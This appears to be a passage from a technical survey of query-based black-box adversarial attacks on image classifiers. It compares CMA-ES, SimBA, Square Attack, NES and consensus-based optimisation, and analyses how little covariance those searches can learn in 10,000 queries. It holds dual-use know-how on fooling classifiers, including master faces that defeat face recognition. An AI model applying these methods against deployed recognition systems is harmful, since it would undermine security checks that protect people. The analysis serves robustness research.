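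The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 224-by-224 image with a budget of 10,000 queries, the side is 50 pixels at first, 25 after 50 steps and 3 after 8,000. The search doesn't adapt to which sizes or places work, and it stores only the current image and its loss.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across the image. A patch can affect a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. With 36 pixels to change and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none.

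Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, another widely used classifier. The attack took an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. All three variants fooled the network on every image, so the averages are comparable. They also used the same acceptance rule and starting stripes, so the shape of the move accounts for the more than fourfold difference between squares and scattered pixels. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the starting stripes alone were usually enough.

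### The rotated valley

A function is separable if a search can find its minimum by optimising each variable on its own. Coordinate-wise search is ideal for such functions, but it can be very slow when the variables interact. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 50\,(x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac12\,(x_1 - x_2)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 99 \\ 99 & 101 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature is 200 along the diagonal (1, 1) and only 2 along the diagonal (1, −1). The graph is a narrow valley that runs at 45 degrees to both axes, with its minimum at (0, 0).

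Start on the valley floor at (1, −1), where f = 2. An exact coordinate search holds x₂ still and finds the best x₁, which solves 101x₁ + 99x₂ = 0. This moves x₁ from 1 to 0.980, and f falls only to 1.98. Any longer move would climb the side of the valley. The next line search moves x₂ to −0.961 and lowers f to 1.90. From then on, every line search multiplies f by

$$\left(\tfrac{99}{101}\right)^2 \approx 0.96,$$

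so reducing f a thousandfold takes about 170 of them.

A search with steps of fixed length does even worse. From (1, −1), a step of 0.2 in either direction along either axis raises f to at least 3.62, so the search would reject all four moves and stop where it started. A step of 0.2 along the valley would lower f to 1.47.

Now suppose that a search samples with a covariance proportional to the inverse Hessian,

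$$H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2525 & -0.2475 \\ -0.2475 & 0.2525 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its candidates spread ten times as far along the valley as across it. If the coordinates are rescaled to match this spread, the valley becomes a round bowl, and two line searches at right angles reach the minimum.

The whole benefit comes from the off-diagonal entries. The two variances are equal, so the distribution of candidates in diagonal CMA-ES should stay roughly round. ZOO's coordinate-wise curvatures would not help either, since both are 101.

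Rotating the valley by 45 degrees removes the problem. The function 100x₁² + x₂² has the same curvatures, 200 and 2, but it is separable in the given coordinates, so coordinate search finds the minimum in two exact line searches. CMA-ES has no correlations to learn here, but it would still have to adapt its steps to be shorter in x₁ than in x₂, which makes it more work than coordinate search.

The axes do not have to be exactly right. The same calculation for other angles gives:

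| Angle between the valley and the nearest axis | Line searches for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 45° | About 170 |
| 10° | About 23 |
| 5° | About 8 |
| 0° | 2 |

A fixed basis with an axis within 10 degrees of the valley's direction avoids most of the slowdown. The example also favors covariance adaptation because it supplies the right matrix, which CMA-ES has to learn from queries.

### Choosing axes for images

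For images, the best-known alternative to the pixel basis is the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of cosine waves ranging from broad, gradual shading to fine stripes. These waves are orthonormal, so SimBA's procedure and its length bound apply unchanged. The cosine version starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds a few more whenever it has tried all the current ones.

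In tests on ResNet-50, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* found that 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the correct class's probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. A vector that helps with neither sign wastes two queries. The waves also lowered the probability by more for the same step size. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median number of queries was 944 with pixels and 582 with waves.

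The targeted results are less clear. The median fell from 7,038 to 4,854 queries, but the mean rose from 7,899 to 8,824 and the success rate dropped from 100% to 96.5%. Low-frequency waves made most images easier to attack, but for some images the search found no adversarial change using them within 60,000 queries. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, waves took slightly more queries than pixels (353 compared with 322).

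These waves may suit photographs because the slopes of nearby pixels are correlated, an observation that Meunier and colleagues cite. If the correlation between two pixels' slopes depends only on how far apart the pixels are, cosine waves are approximately the axes of the slopes' covariance matrix, and the broad waves have the largest variances. Choosing low-frequency waves therefore builds into the search some of what CMA-ES would otherwise have to learn. Tiling does something similar more crudely. Neither choice uses any information about the particular picture, such as which part of it the network relies on.

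The SimBA comparison, however, both rotates the axes and leaves out most of the frequencies. For small steps, the sum of the squared slopes is the same over any complete orthonormal basis, so rotation alone cannot make every direction steeper. Much of the gain probably comes from leaving out frequencies to which the network hardly responds.

*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) takes its axes from a second network that the attacker has full access to. The attack computes this network's Jacobian matrix, which describes how each internal feature responds to each pixel, and uses the singular vectors with the largest singular values. These are the orthogonal image changes that move the features most. The attack then tries adding and subtracting each one, as SimBA does, and recomputes the vectors after each round.

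They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, to attack ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the table, the second column of query counts includes failed runs, each counted as the full budget of 10,000 queries.

| Directions for the trial steps | Mean queries, successful runs | Mean queries, all runs | Success rate | Mean length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel values | 1,433 | 1,519 | 99.0% | 3.96 |
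| Low-frequency cosine waves | 947 | 1,056 | 98.8% | 3.08 |
| Singular vectors from the second network | 383 | 518 | 98.6% | 3.62 |

The add-or-subtract rule is essentially the same in all three rows and the success rates are nearly equal, so most of the difference should come from the directions. But the third row also benefits from using vectors that depend on the image and trying the most influential ones first.

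Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack with less accurate axes. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a network using a copy of it in which they had set a random share of the parameters to zero. The attack averaged 88 queries with an intact copy, 195 with 70% of the parameters left, 382 with 60%, and 700 with half. Cosine waves, which need no second network, took 440, so specialised axes are worth using only if they are reasonably accurate.

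Fixed bases and evolution strategies can also be combined. In 2026, Roith and colleagues ran their population methods over low-resolution patterns, cosine waves and squares. When CMA-ES does well over tiles, the tiles themselves may explain part of its success, since Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of tiles can fool an image classifier without any search.

### Learning the axes, then searching along them

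*Adaptive Coordinate Descent* (Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) learns its axes as CMA-ES does, but searches along them one at a time, without random sampling.

It builds on adaptive encoding, which Hansen introduced in 2008. Hansen showed that CMA-ES amounts to a simpler evolution strategy, which adapts only its mean and step size, combined with a separate procedure that keeps improving the coordinate system. Other algorithms can use this procedure too. When Hansen added it to a strategy that samples from a Cauchy distribution, which depends heavily on the choice of axes, the strategy became roughly a thousand times faster on non-separable functions. *CMA-ES with Radial Basis Function Surrogate for Black-Box Optimization* (2025) uses the learned coordinates to fit an approximation of f that is fast to evaluate. This approximation follows the contours of a rotated ellipsoid more closely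 than one fitted in the original coordinates.

Adaptive coordinate descent keeps a current point, one step size per axis and a matrix B whose columns are the axes. B starts as the identity, so the first round is ordinary coordinate search. For each axis in turn, the program evaluates one point on each side of the current point and moves if either is better. It doubles that axis's step size after a success and halves it after a failure. After going through all d axes, it updates a covariance matrix using the best points among the 2d it has tried, with an evolution path and a rank-mu term like those in CMA-ES. The square root of that matrix becomes the new B.

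On the two-variable Rosenbrock function, plain coordinate descent took 22,231 evaluations and the adaptive version took 325. Across 24 standard test functions, the adaptive version performed about as well as the single-candidate (1+1)-CMA-ES. Versions of CMA-ES with larger populations did better on functions with many local minima, which Loshchilov and colleagues attribute mainly to restarting with ever larger populations.

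They conclude that most of CMA-ES's efficiency comes from the learned coordinate system, and that Gaussian sampling is replaceable, at least in methods that keep a single current point. This is fairly direct evidence that adaptation causes the gains, since the plain and adaptive versions use the same line search. But it comes from test functions with at most 40 variables and a budget of 10,000 evaluations per variable. An attack on a colour image in 16-by-16 tiles has 588 variables and often only 10,000 queries in total, or about 17 per variable.

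Adaptive coordinate descent would need up to 1,176 of those queries before it first changed its axes, and it could change them only eight times in the whole attack. *Accelerated Coordinate Descent with Adaptive Coordinate Frequencies* (Glasmachers and Dogan, 2013) describes a method that keeps the axes fixed and learns only how often to use each one, favoring those along which the search has made good progress. Some label-only attacks similarly use learned variances to choose coordinates. This requires one number per variable, or 588 for the tiled image, whereas a full covariance matrix has 173,166 separate entries.

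## How much of the covariance a limited number of queries can teach

Adapting the covariance in an attack is justified only if the loss has correlated directions, so that some variables work best when they change together. The search must also have enough queries to learn those directions, and using them must lead to the first failure sooner.

### Correlated directions

The usual evidence for the first premise is that neighbouring pixels have correlated slopes, so if brightening one pixel raises the loss, brightening the pixel next to it probably does too. This doesn't establish the premise, because the covariance that suits a curved valley depends on interactions, where changing one pixel alters the effect of changing another. A linear loss could have strongly correlated slopes and no interactions. Interactions do exist in neural networks, which is why the parsimonious attack has to retest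 its blocks, but that doesn't show they are strong enough to create long, narrow valleys.

A tester can exploit correlated slopes without learning anything. Let w be the n numbers that the search controls, and let A be a fixed matrix that turns them into a change δ to the whole image. Then, before any clipping,

$$\delta = A\,w, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\delta) = \sigma^2 A\,C A^{\mathsf T} .$$

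With tiling, each column of A has ones in a single tile and zeros elsewhere. All the pixels in a tile therefore move together even if C stays at the identity, so no queries are needed to learn this correlation.

### Counting the unknowns

According to Loshchilov, a full covariance matrix becomes impossible to store efficiently above 10,000 variables, so an attack that uses such a matrix searches over something smaller than the whole image.

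| What the search controls | Variables | Distinct covariance entries | Queries per variable, budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 0.07 |
| A 32-by-32 pattern in three colours | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 3.3 |
| The lowest eighth of the cosine frequencies in each direction | 2,352 | 2.8 million | 4.3 |
| Tiles of 16 by 16 pixels | 588 | 173,166 | 17 |

Each reduction rules out some changes. Tiling excludes anything that varies within a tile, such as thin lines and fine texture, and forces every edge onto a fixed grid. In untargeted attacks on InceptionV3, Meunier and colleagues found that using 50 tiles instead of 30 raised the success rate but needed more queries. With full CMA-ES, the success rate rose from 98.9% to 99.2% and the mean number of queries from 589 to 630. The diagonal version's success rate rose more, from 97.2% to 98.7%.

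Another option is to enlarge a coarse pattern by smooth interpolation, which removes the hard edges between tiles. But pixels between a point at +ε and a point at −ε then take intermediate values, whereas the strongest permitted changes tend to put most pixels at +ε or −ε. Low-frequency waves exclude fine texture everywhere. Each wave also covers the whole image, so a change confined to one small area requires combining many waves.

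Restricting the search to part of the image keeps the fine detail but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A window of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables, as many as the 32-by-32 pattern, but covers only 2% of the image. If each value may change by at most 0.05, the largest possible change to the window has Euclidean length 2.8, compared with 19.4 for a coarse pattern spread over the whole image. The tester also has to guess which part of the image matters.

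Choosing a tile size may be easier. When Meunier and colleagues tried single random patterns, the number of tiles that fooled a network most often was the same for all three networks and at every perturbation strength tested. A tester could therefore choose a tile size before using any queries on the image under attack.

### What 400 generations change

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) uses the 32-by-32 pattern and copies each value into a 7-by-7 block of pixels. Its CMA-ES draws 25 candidates per generation for up to 400 generations, or at most 10,000 queries. The paper lists no learning rates, so the following calculation assumes the defaults in Hansen's tutorial.

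With 25 candidates, the best 12 receive positive weights proportional to ln 13 − ln i, where i is the candidate's rank. These weights give μ_eff = 7.28. The two learning rates for the covariance are then

$$c_1 = \frac{2}{(n+1.3)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{2}{9{,}445{,}180} \approx 2.12\times10^{-7},$$

$$c_\mu = \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{eff}}-2+1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(n+2)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{10.84}{9{,}449{,}483} \approx 1.15\times10^{-6}.$$

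Each generation therefore replaces about 1.36 millionths of the matrix. After 400 generations, the share that comes from the search's own samples is

$$1-(1-1.36\times10^{-6})^{400} \approx 0.00054,$$

or 0.054%. The rest is still the identity matrix that the search started with. Replacing 63% of the matrix, the usual yardstick for one period of learning, would take about 736,000 generations, or 18 million queries. (Hansen's negative weights change the bookkeeping, but the amounts involved are equally small.)

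The diagonal version learns much faster. Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, found that with only n variances to learn they could multiply the learning rate by (n + 2)/3, which is about 1,025 here. Their own default formula then gives a rate of 0.0013 per generation, and

$$1-(1-0.0013)^{400} \approx 0.41 .$$

The diagonal version, with the tutorial's rates, replaces 43% of its variances in 10,000 queries, whereas full CMA-ES replaces about 0.05% of its matrix in the same number of queries.

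The 0.054% figure is an average over all directions, but the evolution path can concentrate the learning in one of them. This works best on a perfectly steady slope, where every generation favours the same direction. In that case, the default formulas give a rise of about 7% in the variance along the slope over 400 generations. The standard deviation, which determines how far the candidates spread, rises by about 3.5%. That is far more than 0.054%, but too little to speed up an attack noticeably.

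The 41% needs a similar qualification, because it measures how much of the old variances the search has replaced, not how accurate the new ones are. On the same steady slope, a variable with an average squared slope would gain roughly 2% in variance, and one whose squared slope is ten times the average would gain roughly 17%. Diagonal CMA-ES can therefore begin to pick out only the most influential tiles within such a run.

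### Why a higher learning rate is not enough

The learning rate for the full matrix can be raised only so far. According to Hansen, too high a rate makes the matrix degenerate, and experiments put μ_eff/n^1.5 slightly beyond the limit of stability. Even that rate would replace only about 1.7% of the matrix in 400 generations. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2024) also argues that small learning rates are necessary, and proposes adjusting them during the run to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. In *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies*, Akimoto and Hansen (2019) propose rates faster than the defaults for problems with many variables, so a program that uses them would replace more than 0.054% of the matrix.

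The queries also limit how much CMA-ES can learn about the covariance, whatever the learning rate. CMA-ES learns about the loss only through rankings. There are 25! ways to rank 25 candidates, so one generation supplies at most log₂(25!), or about 84 bits of information. Over 400 generations, this comes to at most about 33,500 bits, or one bit for every 141 entries of the full covariance matrix. The diagonal version has at most about 11 bits for each variance.

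Hansen gives another indication of how many samples it takes to estimate a covariance matrix. If a program draws candidates from a perfectly round distribution and estimates the covariance from them without any selection, the estimate will look stretched by chance. Keeping the largest estimated variance within ten times the smallest takes at least 4n candidates, where n is the number of variables. For 3,072 variables that is 12,288 candidates, which exceeds the entire budget of 10,000 queries.

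These limits apply to a search that has to learn an arbitrary matrix. If only a few directions matter, there is much less to learn, and the evolution path can find a single long axis in a number of evaluations proportional to n. Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003) call the number of generations needed to reach a nearly optimal covariance the "adaptation time". Ros and Hansen estimate that learning the full matrix takes an effort of roughly n², which can far exceed the effort of converging afterwards.

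A simpler model can therefore need fewer evaluations even when it ignores real correlations. Ros and Hansen tested stretched, bowl-shaped functions whose variables interact only within separate blocks. With two blocks, the diagonal version of CMA-ES needed fewer evaluations than the full version above 200 variables, and with four blocks it needed fewer at every size. But when all the variables interacted, the diagonal version failed on every problem with more than two variables. Akimoto and Hansen try to get both advantages by learning the variances quickly and the correlations slowly, and by slowing down the variance updates once the search has found strong correlations.

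### What remains of CMA-ES in such a run

If the covariance hardly changes, progress must come from other parts of the algorithm, probably mainly the mean. On a steady slope with 3,072 variables, one generation of 25 candidates moves the mean in an almost random direction. The cosine of the angle between this step and the slope is about 0.06, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is a right angle. But over successive steps, the movements along the slope add up, while the random movements largely cancel. With the default weights and a constant step size, the cosine for the total movement reaches about 0.36 after 40 generations and 0.77 after 400.

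The evolution strategy can therefore find a good direction for the mean within 10,000 queries, because a direction has only 3,072 numbers, compared with 4.7 million for the full covariance matrix. It finds this direction by averaging ranked candidates, which doesn't require adapting the covariance.

Step-size control has a limited effect in a run this short. Its path has a memory of about 330 generations at this size, and a full run lasts only a little longer. On the steady slope, the default formulas first reduce the step size by about 15%, because the path starts at zero and so looks too short. The step size returns to roughly its initial value by generation 400. The initial step size, which the tester chooses, may matter more than its adaptation.

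The results of these runs can come from the coarse pattern, the batches of random candidates, the weighted averaging and, to a small extent, the step size. Under default settings, a version with the covariance matrix C fixed at the identity should do about as well.

An experiment with fewer variables fits this account. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) looked for "master faces", artificial faces that a face-recognition system accepts as many different people. They searched over the 512 input variables of a face-generating network and gave every method 26,400 evaluations. The table shows what share of the people in the training set each method's best face from five runs matched.

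| Method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5.8% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Full CMA-ES | 18.2% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| LM-MA-ES, which remembers a limited set of directions | 18.3% | 17.1% | 17.4% |

With Hansen's default settings, 1,200 generations of 22 candidates would replace about 5% of the full matrix at this size, so it is unsurprising that storing all 131,328 entries brought no advantage over storing a small set of directions. Both methods clearly beat random search, but random search also lacks a moving mean, and Friedlander and colleagues did not include a version with a fixed covariance. We therefore cannot tell from their results how much the remembered directions helped.

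### Eighty variables

With even fewer variables, the search has time to replace most of its covariance matrix, but the new matrix may still be wrong. Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Hessian Learning*, tested default CMA-ES on a bowl-shaped function with 80 variables and random noise added to the inputs. The steepest direction had 10,000 times the curvature of the shallowest. After 30,000 evaluations, they inverted the learned covariance matrix and found that the spectrum of the inverse, the list of curvatures along its main axes, did not match the true one.

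This search had 375 evaluations per variable, compared with 3.3 in the attack on the 32-by-32 pattern. At Hansen's current default rates and batch size, 30,000 evaluations would replace about 90% of the initial matrix. The function was also separable, so there were no correlations to find.

Shir and colleagues blame the low learning rate in part, but mainly the step size. As the search nears the minimum, its steps shrink towards zero and it practically stops exploring. In this experiment, noise in the inputs probably also determined more of the rankings as the steps shrank. Their modified algorithm, FOCAL, raises the learning rate to 4% per generation and prevents the steps from vanishing. It recovered the spectrum accurately with the same number of evaluations.

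The same contrast appeared in a laboratory experiment. A computer adjusted 80 settings of a laser pulse to maximise a crystal's light output at twice the original frequency. Here the variables do interact, and theory predicts the curvatures. Default CMA-ES again produced the wrong curvature spectrum, while FOCAL's matched the prediction. In a second laser experiment, with rubidium vapour, FOCAL's results showed that only six of the 80 directions mattered, so a problem with many variables can have a simple structure.

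In an attack, unlike in these experiments, the classifier usually gives the same scores each time it sees the same image, and the search ends long before its steps shrink to nothing. The more relevant finding is that CMA-ES can reach the best solution without having learned the right covariance. A successful attack is therefore not evidence that CMA-ES learned the shape of the loss.

### Stopping at the first failure

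The third premise would be in doubt even if learning the covariance took no queries, because an attack stops as soon as the label changes, which may happen far from a minimum. Take the bowl f = 50x₁² + ½x₂² again, and start at (1, 1), where f = 50.5. Suppose first that the classifier fails once f drops below 20. Reducing x₁ from 1 to 0.62 is enough, without changing x₂. The slope points almost exactly along x₁, so a search using a round cloud of candidates easily finds the right direction.

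A cloud shaped like the inverse Hessian would put most of its spread into x₂. If it had the same total variance as the round cloud, its steps along x₁ would be about seven times shorter. Even the ideal covariance would therefore slow the search here until the step size grew to compensate.

Now suppose the classifier fails only when f drops below 0.1. The search must then bring x₂ below 0.45 as well, by moving along the shallow floor of the valley. Steps that suit the steep direction are far too short for this, so a learned covariance helps a great deal. Whether curvature matters depends on how far the loss has to fall before the label changes.

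Untargeted attacks with a generous limit on the change should resemble the first case, and targeted attacks or those with a tight limit should resemble the second. Meunier and colleagues similarly argued that untargeted attacks favour fast random exploration, while targeted ones need more precision and favour methods that adapt a step size for each variable. They also noted that the first queries of an evolution strategy are close to random search, which already works well with tiles.

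Hansen recommends factorising the covariance matrix only once every ⌊1/(10n(c₁ + c_μ))⌋ generations. For 3,072 variables and 25 candidates, this is every 23 generations, or every 575 queries. Until the first factorisation, CMA-ES keeps sampling from its initial spherical distribution. Given the same random numbers, it proposes the same images as a version that never adapts its covariance. In the untargeted attacks by Qiu and colleagues with a limit of 0.05, the median number of queries for CMA-ES was between 3 and 53, depending on the network. On this schedule, covariance adaptation would have played no part in fooling the networks on at least half of the images.

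## Comparisons on image classifiers that return scores

If the covariance barely changes during an ordinary attack, something else must explain why CMA-ES has done well against image classifiers. Published comparisons provide some evidence of what that is, but they nearly always compare whole algorithms, which differ in batch size, step-size rule, starting point and sometimes loss, as well as in the covariance.

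The broadest recent comparison is the one that Roith and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in September 2026. Their main subject is consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which keeps a population of candidates and pulls them towards a weighted average. If f is the function to minimise, the average is

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}} .$$

Better candidates count for more, and a large α puts nearly all the weight on the best one. Each candidate then moves to

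$$x_n' = x_n - \tau\,(x_n - c) + \sqrt{\tau}\,\sigma\,(x_n - c)\odot \xi_n, \qquad \xi_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where τ sets how far it moves and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The noise in each variable is proportional to the candidate's distance from the average in that variable, so the search explores most where the population still disagrees. CBO therefore adapts a scale for every variable, somewhat as diagonal CMA-ES does, but it learns no correlations.

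The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and InceptionV3 on ImageNet. They ran the experiments in the rows marked "own". They copied the CMA-ES rows for ImageNet from Meunier and colleagues and the Square Attack row from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The query counts are means over successful runs, so they are comparable only where the success rates are close.

| Setting | Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Figures |
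|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted, all pixels; limit 0.05 per value; budget 10,000 | NES | 100% | 1,823 | Own |
| | CBO | 100% | 494 | Own |
| | Diagonal CMA-ES | 100% | 840 | Own |
| ImageNet, untargeted, low resolution; limit 0.05 per value; budget 10,000 | NES | 98.4% | 1,388 | Own |
| | CBO | 98.5% | 417 | Own |
| | Diagonal CMA-ES, 30 tiles | 97.2% | 533 | Copied |
| | Full CMA-ES, 50 tiles | 99.2% | 630 | Copied |
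| ImageNet, targeted, low resolution; limit 0.05 per value; budget 100,000 | NES | 98.3% | 10,164 | Own |
| | CBO | 96.5% | 14,478 | Own |
| | Diagonal CMA-ES, 50 tiles | 94.0% | 6,768 | Copied |
| | Full CMA-ES, 50 tiles | 100% | 6,662 | Copied |
| ImageNet, untargeted, cosine waves; Euclidean length at most 3; budget 10,000 | NES | 68.7% | 3,418 | Own |
| | CBO | 19.6% | 1,175 | Own |
| | CBO, one wave per move | 59.1% | 1,223 | Own |
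| | SimBA, without the length limit | 86.9% | 2,112 | Own |
| ImageNet, untargeted, square patches; limit 0.05 per value; budget 10,000 | NES | 70.4% | 3,267 | Own |
| | CBO | 79.1% | 380 | Own |
| | CBO, adding random squares | 98.8% | 227 | Own |
| | Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | Copied |

On CIFAR-10, diagonal CMA-ES needed less than half as many queries as NES, and CBO needed fewer still. Roith and colleagues ran no other version of CMA-ES themselves. The learned variances are only one of several differences between diagonal CMA-ES and their NES.

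The methods also differ in their starting spread, which could matter a lot. Their NES starts at the unchanged image and samples with a standard deviation of only 0.001, because it uses the samples to estimate a slope. CBO starts with a scattered population, and some of its first candidates may already fool the network. In the low-resolution attacks on VGG-16, CBO's median was 10 queries, the size of one batch, compared with 154 for NES.

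How the algorithm weights its candidates seems to matter much less. Roith and colleagues also tested consensus hopping, which samples from a round Gaussian like NES but weights the candidates exponentially, as CBO does. It averaged 1,833 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,390 in the untargeted low-resolution attacks on InceptionV3, almost exactly the same as NES. This suggests that changing the weighting formula is unlikely to produce large gains, although the comparison doesn't test ranking.

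Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO suits easy attacks and does worst on targeted ImageNet attacks. Their InceptionV3 results support this, but their results for the other networks are mixed. In targeted attacks on VGG-16, CBO averaged 3,591 queries with a 99.8% success rate, while NES averaged 4,662 queries with a 99.9% success rate.

### Two losses in one comparison

In the untargeted low-resolution attacks, CBO appears to need about a third fewer queries than full CMA-ES. However, CBO used the margin loss, while the copied CMA-ES figures come from attacks with the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy therefore does not reward concentrating the remaining probability on a single wrong class, which is what changes the label.

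Meunier and colleagues also ran their attacks with a margin loss. With this loss, full CMA-ES with 50 tiles succeeded on 99.4% of images with a mean of 491 queries, compared with 99.2% and 630 under cross-entropy. If each failed run counts as 10,000 queries, CMA-ES with the margin loss averages about 548 queries over all runs, compared with 560 for CBO, so CBO no longer appears to lead. The remaining difference of 12 queries means little because the two groups attacked different samples of images.

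With the same loss and tiles, the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy sampling succeeded on 98.8% of images, with a mean of 347 queries on those images. Over all runs it averaged about 463 queries, fewer than CMA-ES or CBO, even though it has no covariance matrix.

### The number of candidates

*Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared CMA-ES with three other evolutionary methods on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each attack searched over all 784 pixels for a change that would make the network choose its second most likely class, and stopped at the first success. The study measured the size of the change but not the number of queries. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change for two population sizes.

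| Method | 25 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple genetic algorithm | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| PEPG, which learns one variance per variable | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| OpenAI-ES, with fixed round sampling | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| CMA-ES | 1.46 | 1.83 |

In tests by Luo and colleagues, CMA-ES performed best with 25 candidates but worst with 100, though they conclude that it performs best. They suspect that a larger selected group adds noise to the update on an easy problem. On CIFAR-10, where they tested only CMA-ES, the larger population did better, with a length of 2.83 compared with 3.43 for the smaller one.

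These lengths may mostly reflect the initial step size, which appears to have been 0.05. A random candidate with 784 independent values of that standard deviation has a length of about 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the length is about 2.8. The best CMA-ES results, 1.46 and 2.83, are barely longer, so the experiment offers little evidence that CMA-ES had learned a useful covariance.

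The comparison by Qiu and colleagues in 2021 looks much more favourable to CMA-ES. On ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.87% of images, compared with 89.83% for NES and 70.68% for the (1+1) strategy. The gap grew as the task became harder:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | CMA-ES | NES | (1+1) strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, limit 0.05 | 99.87% | 89.83% | 70.68% |
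| Untargeted, limit 0.03 | 99.60% | 71.01% | 48.61% |
| Untargeted, limit 0.01 | 83.53% | 35.70% | 22.13% |
| Targeted | 77.09% | 4.24% | 6.22% |

But CMA-ES had 25 candidates per generation and NES had one. NES weights each random step by its loss, and with a single candidate there is no other loss to compare it with. The objective in the untargeted attacks was the cross-entropy loss, which is never negative, so the standard formula would move the search towards every candidate, good or bad, and farther when the loss was high. In the targeted attacks, the search would move away from every candidate because the objective was the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. Such steps still follow the slope on average, but they are very noisy. Qiu and colleagues themselves suggest that the population might explain the advantage of CMA-ES.

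The (1+1) strategy may also have suffered from how the program enforced the limit. The program drew starting values from a standard normal distribution and clipped them to the permitted range. With a limit of 0.05, about 96% of the values start out clipped, so the first perturbation is nearly a random pattern of 0.05 and −0.05. A small change to a clipped value usually leaves the image unchanged, so a method that tries one candidate at a time can easily get stuck once the step size has shrunk.

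NES does far better with more candidates. Roith and colleagues' version drew 50 at a time, in opposite pairs so that the constant part of the loss cancels out. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images with the same limit and budget, almost the same rate as Qiu and colleagues' CMA-ES, but averaged 1,054 queries over all runs, compared with 294 for CMA-ES. Roith and colleagues warn that unexplained differences in set-up make a direct comparison with Qiu and colleagues' figures unreliable. Still, NES's higher success rate with more candidates is a strong reason not to attribute the ten-point gap to the covariance.

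Roith and colleagues also tested whether sharing information helps candidates. In 50 attacks with CBO and random squares, they compared a population that moved towards its average with one in which every candidate searched alone. The population that shared information needed fewer queries on average. The test was small, but the two populations differed only in whether their candidates interacted.

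### Step size and covariance

Meunier and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of the parts of CMA-ES, because they ran several methods on the same network with the same tiles, loss and limit. These are their untargeted results on InceptionV3 with 50 tiles and the cross-entropy loss. The last column counts each failed run as 10,000 queries.

| Method | What it adapts | Success rate | Mean queries, successful runs | Mean queries, all runs |
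|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Nothing | 38.2% | 527 | 6,380 |
| (1+1), Gaussian | Position and step size | 92.8% | 661 | 1,330 |
| (1+1), Cauchy | Position and step size | 97.3% | 510 | 770 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | Mean, step size and variances | 98.7% | 623 | 740 |
| Full CMA-ES | Mean, step size and covariance | 99.2% | 630 | 700 |

Moving the centre of the search and adapting the step size together account for nearly nine-tenths of the total reduction in queries, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Replacing the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution accounts for most of the rest. Going from the Cauchy method to full CMA-ES, which also introduces batches and weighted averaging, reduces the count by only about 70 queries per image.

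CMA-ES has a larger advantage over the single-candidate methods on harder tasks. In targeted attacks on InceptionV3 with a budget of 100,000 queries, the Cauchy method succeeded on 83.2% of images, diagonal CMA-ES on 94.0% and full CMA-ES on 100%. Meunier and colleagues conclude that the full version is more precise but much slower.

The large number of variables makes that weak evidence for learned correlations. The "50 tiles" appear to be tiles per side, since 50 equal squares cannot fill a square image. That makes 2,500 squares, or 7,500 variables with a separate value for each colour. Meunier and colleagues left the optimisers' default settings unchanged. At Hansen's default learning rates, the 6,662 queries of an average targeted attack would replace only about 0.006% of a covariance matrix that large.

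Full CMA-ES therefore behaved almost as if its covariance were fixed at the identity. Its advantage over the Cauchy method probably came from averaging many ranked candidates. Its advantage over diagonal CMA-ES is more surprising, because only the diagonal version had time to adapt its covariance noticeably. Perhaps the learned variances were noisy, and on some images the search stopped exploring tiles needed for a successful attack.

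The medians fit this explanation. Diagonal CMA-ES had a lower median query count than full CMA-ES in both targeted attacks (3,797 versus 4,692) and untargeted attacks (191 versus 259). Learning variances seems to have sped up the typical attack while making failure more likely on difficult images. A run with a fixed covariance would test this directly, but Meunier and colleagues did not include one.

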